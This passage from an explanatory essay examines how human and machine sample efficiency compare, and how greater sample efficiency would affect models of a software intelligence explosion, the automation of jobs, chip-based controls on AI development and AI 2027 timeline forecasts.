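Multiplying the factors of 100 for identifying words, 5 for updating beliefs and 2.5 for choosing where to look would give a total headroom of 1,250. That total would be correct only for a task in which a person had all three losses in full, one after another.

Suppose a sailor has to work out which of two beacons is ahead. Both flash red and white in random order, but one is red more often. In thick fog, the sailor uses only a tenth of the available information about the colour of each flash, and gives this information a third of the weight it deserves, as people do with poker chips. Here the losses multiply, so the sailor needs 30 times as many flashes as an ideal learner to become equally confident.

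On a clear night, the sailor sees every colour correctly, so the factor of 10 disappears. The factor of 3 also disappears if the two beacons were equally likely at the start and the sailor only has to name the likelier one, just as it does when people only have to name the likelier bag of chips. The headroom is then 1, even though the sailor's eyes and reasoning have not improved.

Multiplying measured factors together can also count the same loss twice. In the moving-dot task, people learned slowly partly because they perceived or remembered the dots' directions poorly, so multiplying the result by a separate factor for perception would count that loss again.

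The factors vary even within one kind of task. Phillips and Edwards found that people underweighted each chip less when it was weaker evidence. Most evidence outside the laboratory is probably weak and unreliable, so a factor from a task with strong, clear evidence could be too high for everyday life.

### Why nobody has calculated an ideal learner of English

An ideal learner needs a complete list of hypotheses, a prior probability for each, and the exact probability of the data under each one. Trenti and colleagues designed their task to supply all of these, but the calculation was still slow. With four patches of dots and four directions, the ideal learner had to consider 96 arrangements on every trial, once for a faster target and again for a slower one. A desktop computer took about 75 minutes to simulate the learner at one noise setting. With ten patches and ten directions, there would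 be about 36 million arrangements.

For English, the list of hypotheses would have to cover every possible grammar, vocabulary and set of facts that people might talk about. Nobody can write down such a list or say how probable any given conversation would be under each hypothesis, and faster computers would not change that.

The ideal learner's prior would also largely determine the estimate. A learner that already expected something very close to English would need only a few sentences to learn the language, while one that considered every computable pattern would need far more. To measure the room above human learning fairly, we would have to give the ideal learner a newborn child's prior knowledge, which nobody knows how to specify.

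Science is harder still, because the right hypothesis may be a theory that nobody has thought of. Much of a scientist's work is inventing theories and choosing experiments, so counting observations leaves out a large part of what makes science slow.

Researchers could still measure the headroom on parts of these tasks. They could teach people one of the invented languages that McCoy and Griffiths used, and compare how many strings people need to learn it with how many the existing Bayesian learner needs. This would cover learning simple grammatical rules, but not learning what words mean.

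A machine that learns from fewer samples than a person also shows that people have some headroom, even if nobody can calculate the ideal. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best human experts with less than half as much experimental computing time. If the experts had equally useful prior knowledge, their headroom on those tasks was at least 2.3. Such comparisons can only raise the minimum estimate of human headroom, so they cannot be used to determine how close the machine is to the limit.

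### How far people are ahead of machines

Davidson and Houlden express their limit relative to the human brain, so AI's total room for improvement depends on how far it is behind people now. Estimates of this gap differ by several orders of magnitude.

Patel gives the largest estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he argues that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. He doubts that developers have narrowed this gap much in recent years. His newest evidence is that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect training data by querying a public model, but can't see the methods its developer used to train it. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those methods were the main source of progress.

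The argument that better data drives progress is reasonable, but it is little help in estimating the size of the human lead. Rivals could also catch up by reading published research or hiring each other's staff. Estimates of that lead range from thousands-fold to millions-fold, largely depending on whether we count everything a person sees and hears or only words. Even the gap in words might shrink from 250,000-fold to between 70-fold and 1,700-fold if developers used far more computation on the same text.

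Byrnes agrees that current methods lack something fundamental. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that someone will eventually discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have. His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a single learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, starting with random connections. Its design fits in a small genome and has changed little since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used it to learn to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared it for.

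Byrnes guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of many gaming cards. But a card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 300 years for the 10²⁴ operations in Cotra's estimate, so his guess also requires human learning to take much less computation than she assumed.

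Byrnes addresses the objection that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He replies that simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that nobody had yet solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake. He expects language models to be just another research tool in the search for the algorithm.

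The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap between human and machine sample efficiency comes from unfair comparisons, such as an adult with decades of experience against a network that starts with random weights, or a human brain against a program small enough to run in a car. It predicts that familiar methods will close most of the remaining gap, including larger networks, world models, reuse of old data and text that models generate themselves. Because nearly all of these methods use more computation on each real sample, the essay predicts that training a human-level system will take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best gaming card can provide.

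It also argues that the brain probably doesn't have a much better rule for adjusting its connections. Most proposed models of that rule are local and tolerate noise because brain cells have to work that way, and computers have no such restrictions. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) makes the same point more strongly, noting that every biologically realistic learning rule proposed since 1949 has done worse than the standard method for training neural networks, or at best about as well. This is fairly strong evidence against Byrnes's view, although the brain could use a rule that nobody has thought of.

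*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also questions whether people learn quickly because they choose their own data. This could in theory explain the whole gap, but children do not seem to choose efficiently, since they may watch the same video hundreds of times. The essay suggests instead that the brain is a huge network that learns in very large steps from a small and varied set of data. Such a network would perform poorly for a long time, memorise little and eventually generalise well. The proposal needs no new learning rule, and developers could test it by training a model with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. The idea is speculative, and its author considers it unlikely.

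Training networks on a fixed, child-sized dataset with increasing computation would help decide between these views. If the LessWrong essay is right, the networks should keep getting closer to human performance. If Patel or Byrnes is right, they should stop improving well short of it. Kim and colleagues came close to running this experiment with 200 million tokens of web text. Their networks levelled off at a loss that standard training would need about five times as much text to reach. This result favours Patel and Byrnes only weakly, because the networks saw only text and had no world model to practise in.

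## What greater sample efficiency would change in an AI takeoff

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which the researchers spend 60 waiting for data and 40 thinking. An AI system that thinks 30 times as fast would cut the thinking to 1.3 weeks. The project would then take 61.3 weeks, making it only 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it just under 1.7 times as fast.

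To shorten the wait, the system has to manage with fewer samples. If w is the share of the project that goes on waiting, d is the factor by which the number of samples falls, and s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w/d + (1 − w)/s)

| Change | Weeks waiting | Weeks thinking | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Thinking 30 times as fast | 60 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
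| A fortieth of the data | 1.5 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Thinking 30 times as fast, with a quarter of the data | 15 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Thinking 30 times as fast, with a fortieth of the data | 1.5 | 1.3 | 35 |

Faster thinking and greater sample efficiency speed up the project far more together than separately. Needing a fortieth of the data makes the project 2.4 times as fast if people still do the thinking, but 22 times as fast if a system that thinks 30 times as fast as people is already doing it.

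Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In the forecast behind that scenario, people working without AI would need an estimated 3.4 years to get from a superhuman AI coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If 60% of that time were spent waiting for data, AI that thought 30 times as fast would still need about two years. If it also needed only a fortieth of the data, it would take about five weeks.

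### Waits that fewer samples do not shorten

The formula applies only when samples arrive one after another, so that half as many take half as long. But samples often arrive together. A plant breeder comparing wheat varieties waits one season for the harvest whether she plants ten plots or 1,000, so a more sample-efficient learner would need less land but just as much time.

A clinical trial involves both kinds of wait. Suppose doctors take two years to recruit 1,000 patients and then follow each one for five years. If 250 patients were enough, recruitment would take six months, and the trial would take 5.5 years instead of seven. A fourfold saving in data would make the trial only 1.3 times as fast. If half of the 60 weeks in the research project were a fixed wait of this kind, the speed-up in the last row of the table would be 3, not 35. A better learner could shorten a fixed wait only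 if early measurements contained information about the result, such as a blood test at six months that predicted who would be ill after five years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. Their example is drug development, where AI may well speed up discovery, but trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also ask whether simulated testing or different regulatory procedures could make trials faster.

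Their argument also applies to AI that learns from very few samples. A machine might need data from only 50 patients to infer with confidence that a drug works, but this saves no time if the law requires 1,000. It would save time only if regulators accepted the machine's inference or could check it themselves.

However, an AI company experimenting on its own computers can accept a result without a regulator's approval. Slow institutions are therefore a stronger reason to expect gradual effects on medicine than to expect slow AI research. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers AI agents produced.

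### How fast a software intelligence explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed. The model counts "software" as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would.

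| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress at the start, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to extra researchers working in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. After each doubling of software, the model calculates how long the next one will take:

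next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling takes 11 days with the median initial speed-up. The next doubling takes 3% less time with the median values of r and p, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4.

The model also assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration therefore ends when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limit, where r₀ is the starting value of r. If r starts at its median value, this is a sixth of the way, or about two of the 11 orders of magnitude. If r starts at 3.6, it is 72% of the way.

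Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress at recent rates took place within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years in 18%. Progress here includes gains from both chips and software, which they assume have contributed equally, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. The median initial speed-up of 8 exceeds that.

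Three years of progress would multiply effective compute by a thousand, and six years would multiply it by a million. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a millionfold increase might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable and four times as fast.

The distance to the limit matters most for the more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one year. This outcome is impossible in the 40% of runs where the limit is less than ten years of progress away. Its overall chance is 18%, so its chance in the remaining 60% of runs is about 30%. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over, the overall chance rises to 32%. But this variant also starts further from the limit and has a higher r, which probably explains most of the difference.

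Most of the progress that Davidson and Houlden assume is possible lies beyond human learning efficiency. If nothing could learn more efficiently than the brain, AI could only catch up with people. That would take at most six years' worth of progress, so AI could not make ten years of progress in one year. But Davidson and Houlden measure progress in training computation, so their model would not count a method that saves samples by using more computation, such as training an ensemble on the same text.

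Sample efficiency also affects the initial speed-up. In AI research, a sample is often an experiment, and experiments use chips. In the project formula, researchers need the same number of experiments however well they think, so thinking 30 times faster gives a speed-up of only 1.6. Davidson and Houlden's formula lets extra thinking replace some experiments. The pace of progress rises with the square root of thinking speed, so the same 30-fold increase gives a speed-up of 5.5, and having more researchers raises it to 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

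There is some evidence that experiments limit research less rigidly than the project formula assumes. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress only 40% more slowly. But this was a guess about a tenfold cut, and replacing each researcher with 30 fast AI systems would reduce the computing power available for each hour of thought by much more than that.

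The evidence for the median r is weaker. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 because software improvements also make AI more capable, and then lower it to 1.2, partly because the stock of chips would no longer grow. Changing a few of these judgements would put r below 1, and progress would then slow after the initial jump. In a later Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson says that some algorithms only show their value in ever larger training runs, and that this could very plausibly prevent an accelerating explosion.

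### Why inefficient learning can still pay

The model starts with AI that can do all the research at an AI company. Developers might get that far without making AI as sample-efficient as people, because they can spread the cost of training over every copy of the AI.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who must read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that training, since the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way because the model then works in billions of sessions.

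Suppose it costs $50 million to teach a model a job. The cost for each worker it could replace is $50 if a million people do that job, but $500,000 if only 100 do. A learner that needed a fortieth of the data might cut the $500,000 to $12,500. Greater sample efficiency would therefore make little difference to the automation of common office work, but it would make many rarer jobs worth automating.

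Some common jobs are also hard to train for in advance because workers keep meeting unfamiliar problems. Patel counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. He says the AI companies plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently can do this.

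### Research without textbooks

Davidson expects AI systems working alone to match a company's human researchers while still needing far more data than people to learn a new skill. The systems would make up for this weakness by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. People would probably still do the parts of the research with little training data.

A reader of the Forethought newsletter objects that AI research is always changing, so researchers have to keep updating their judgement about which ideas are promising. If AI learns slowly from new results, its judgement will soon be out of date. Progress on a fixed stock of chips might then not be able to accelerate until AI is roughly as sample-efficient as people.

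*TasteVal* found that the best model already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts, which counts against the strongest form of this objection. But the models in that test relied on known methods, which their training text covers thoroughly. The objection is about methods too new for that text to cover.

Davidson accepts that this would slow AI down, and calls the slowdown a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs that people wrote, not just from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents something as important, no such material will exist. A few papers would not be enough to teach the new method to an inefficient learner, so the AI would have to write a large and varied collection of examples, which takes computation and may work less well than human text.

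He expects a similar slowdown once training data reaches the quality of the best human work. Developers can currently improve their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations. Improving the data beyond that level will require AI to produce work better than anything in its training data, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each example.

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because both make every step harder by about the same factor. For example, if the first stage of an explosion would have taken four months and the next stage one month, the first might take six months and the next six weeks. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the total time.

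The assumption that every step becomes harder by the same amount is questionable. Each new method could move AI research further from anything people have written about, so the added difficulty might grow for a while. Davidson answers that the AI would improve its own learning methods until it no longer depended on human text. In that case, the explosion would need greater sample efficiency fairly early, as well as produce it.

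### Learning other people's jobs

Even after an explosion in AI research, AI would initially lack data about how to do most other jobs. Davidson argues that it would learn them quickly, but his argument assumes that a learning method developed inside a data centre would also work well outside it.

He distinguishes between trained networks and the methods that train them. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, but people also use it to study string theory. AI companies could test for transfer directly by developing a method on mathematics and coding, then seeing how quickly it learned accounting software or an online game.

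These examples show that learning methods can work in new domains, but not that they remain sample-efficient there. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games, and transformers need a lot of data for almost everything they learn from scratch. A method may also be efficient in one domain because of a prior that doesn't fit another. People are the only good example of a general, sample-efficient learner. Davidson's proposed tests would therefore have to measure how many samples a method needs in each new domain, not just whether it eventually succeeds.

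If a method did transfer, collecting the data for common jobs might not take long. Davidson suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. In four months they would record more than 300 years of work. If a person takes ten years to master the job, this would be enough for an AI system that needed 30 times as much experience as a person. A system that needed 1,000 times as much would require 10,000 years of recordings, or 30,000 people recording for four months.

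Sample efficiency above the human level would save the most time in jobs that few people can do, because developers couldn't collect samples faster by recruiting more people to record. If only one person knows how to run an old chemical plant, four months of recording gives four months of experience. An AI system that learned only as efficiently as a person would need a full apprenticeship.

Companies may also refuse to share their data, which Davidson considers a more serious uncertainty than the time needed for recording. A company whose main advantage is its know-how has little reason to help train an AI system that its competitors can use. But he says an AI company could pay a high price for the data, or train a separate system that works only for the company that supplied it.

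These deals could still fail. In an example Davidson invented, three companies earn $3 a year between them. If all three sold their data, the industry's profit would rise to $9. If only two sold, it would rise to $5, but the company that held out could take $4 of that. At least one company would get $3 or less from a deal among all three, so it would do better by holding out.

A more sample-efficient learner would weaken a company's bargaining position if others had similar data, because the AI company could learn enough from whichever one agreed first. Greater sample efficiency would not help the AI company if each company had knowledge that nobody else did. Davidson guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

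### Practice in the real world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies will have to deploy their systems throughout the economy before those systems can become superhuman at most jobs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reed claims that AI, like people, becomes good at what it practises. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed argues that greater sample efficiency does not help if there are no relevant samples.

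He doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An isolated AI system could not tell whether it was getting better at a job or only at the simulated version. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. In business, the necessary information may not exist until customers decide what to buy, so no simulator could supply it.

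Reed is right that someone has to collect the first real samples, but sample efficiency determines how many more the learner needs, and so how long it must practise. If AI could learn a new job from as little practice as a teenager needs to learn to drive, practising in the real world might delay it by days or weeks rather than years.

Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop such a fast learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. GPT-6 Astra later used fewer actions than the median tested person on nearly every level of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which weakens his argument.

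However, those games give immediate feedback and have clear goals. Someone who runs a company may get only a few meaningful results a year, all of them affected by luck, and no learner can extract more information from those results than they contain. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger for work with slow, unreliable feedback than for work where feedback arrives within minutes.

### Counting chips

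Governments can limit who develops advanced AI by restricting the supply of chips, because training a leading model currently takes a very large number of them. This becomes harder if a more sample-efficient learning method also needs much less computation.

A modern data-centre chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. On Davidson and Houlden's estimates of training computation, the number of chips needed, if they ran at full speed for a year, would be:

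| Assumption about training | Operations | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| First system able to do all AI research | 10²⁸ | about 320,000 |
| The same system after a thousandfold gain in efficiency | 10²⁵ | about 320 |
| As efficient as a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ | about 32 |

Inspectors could hardly miss a data centre with 320,000 chips, but 32 chips would fit in a single room. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card would be enough for human-level AI, governments would have almost no chance of controlling it by restricting access to chips once the method became known.

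If machines instead reach human sample efficiency by spending more computation on each sample, as with world models and ensembles, developers may still need large data centres, and chip controls would remain useful. But total computation could fall even so. For example, a developer who needed a thousandth of the samples and spent 100 times as much computation on each would use a tenth as much in total. And if training took 1,000 times as much computation as a gaming card could perform in a given time, about 100 data-centre chips could do it in that time. Chip controls would therefore remain effective only if the extra computation per sample kept the total very high.

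Controls on training also do little to limit who uses a model afterwards. A company might need a large data centre to train a model that then runs on a few chips, so anyone who stole the parameters could run it, though they would still find it hard to train a much better successor.

Greater sample efficiency would also make it harder to control AI through data. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have more power over AI companies than they realise, and suggests this could give Europe an advantage. That power depends on AI needing a lot of their data. If computation can replace most of that data, bargaining power shifts from the owners of data to the owners of chips.

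### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects these questions to become urgent soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

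Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish member of the group had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their earlier models gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

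The group uses several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste points to the end of 2027 or earlier. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work points to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

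None of these methods has a separate input for sample efficiency. The group's previous forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), relied on effective compute, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. Effective compute combines all improvements in algorithms and data, so a gain in sample efficiency would affect that forecast only as part of the total.

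The prediction of a superhuman AI researcher therefore does not assume that AI will first learn as efficiently as people. The recent trends could continue for some time with models that need huge amounts of data, as Davidson expects.

The forecast that AI will beat experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 depends more on sample efficiency, because it includes jobs for which little data exists. If the superhuman researcher arrived in July 2027, AI would have less than six months left to learn those jobs. In Davidson's plan, recording people at work would take four of those months, and the plan works only if AI can already learn efficiently from the recordings.
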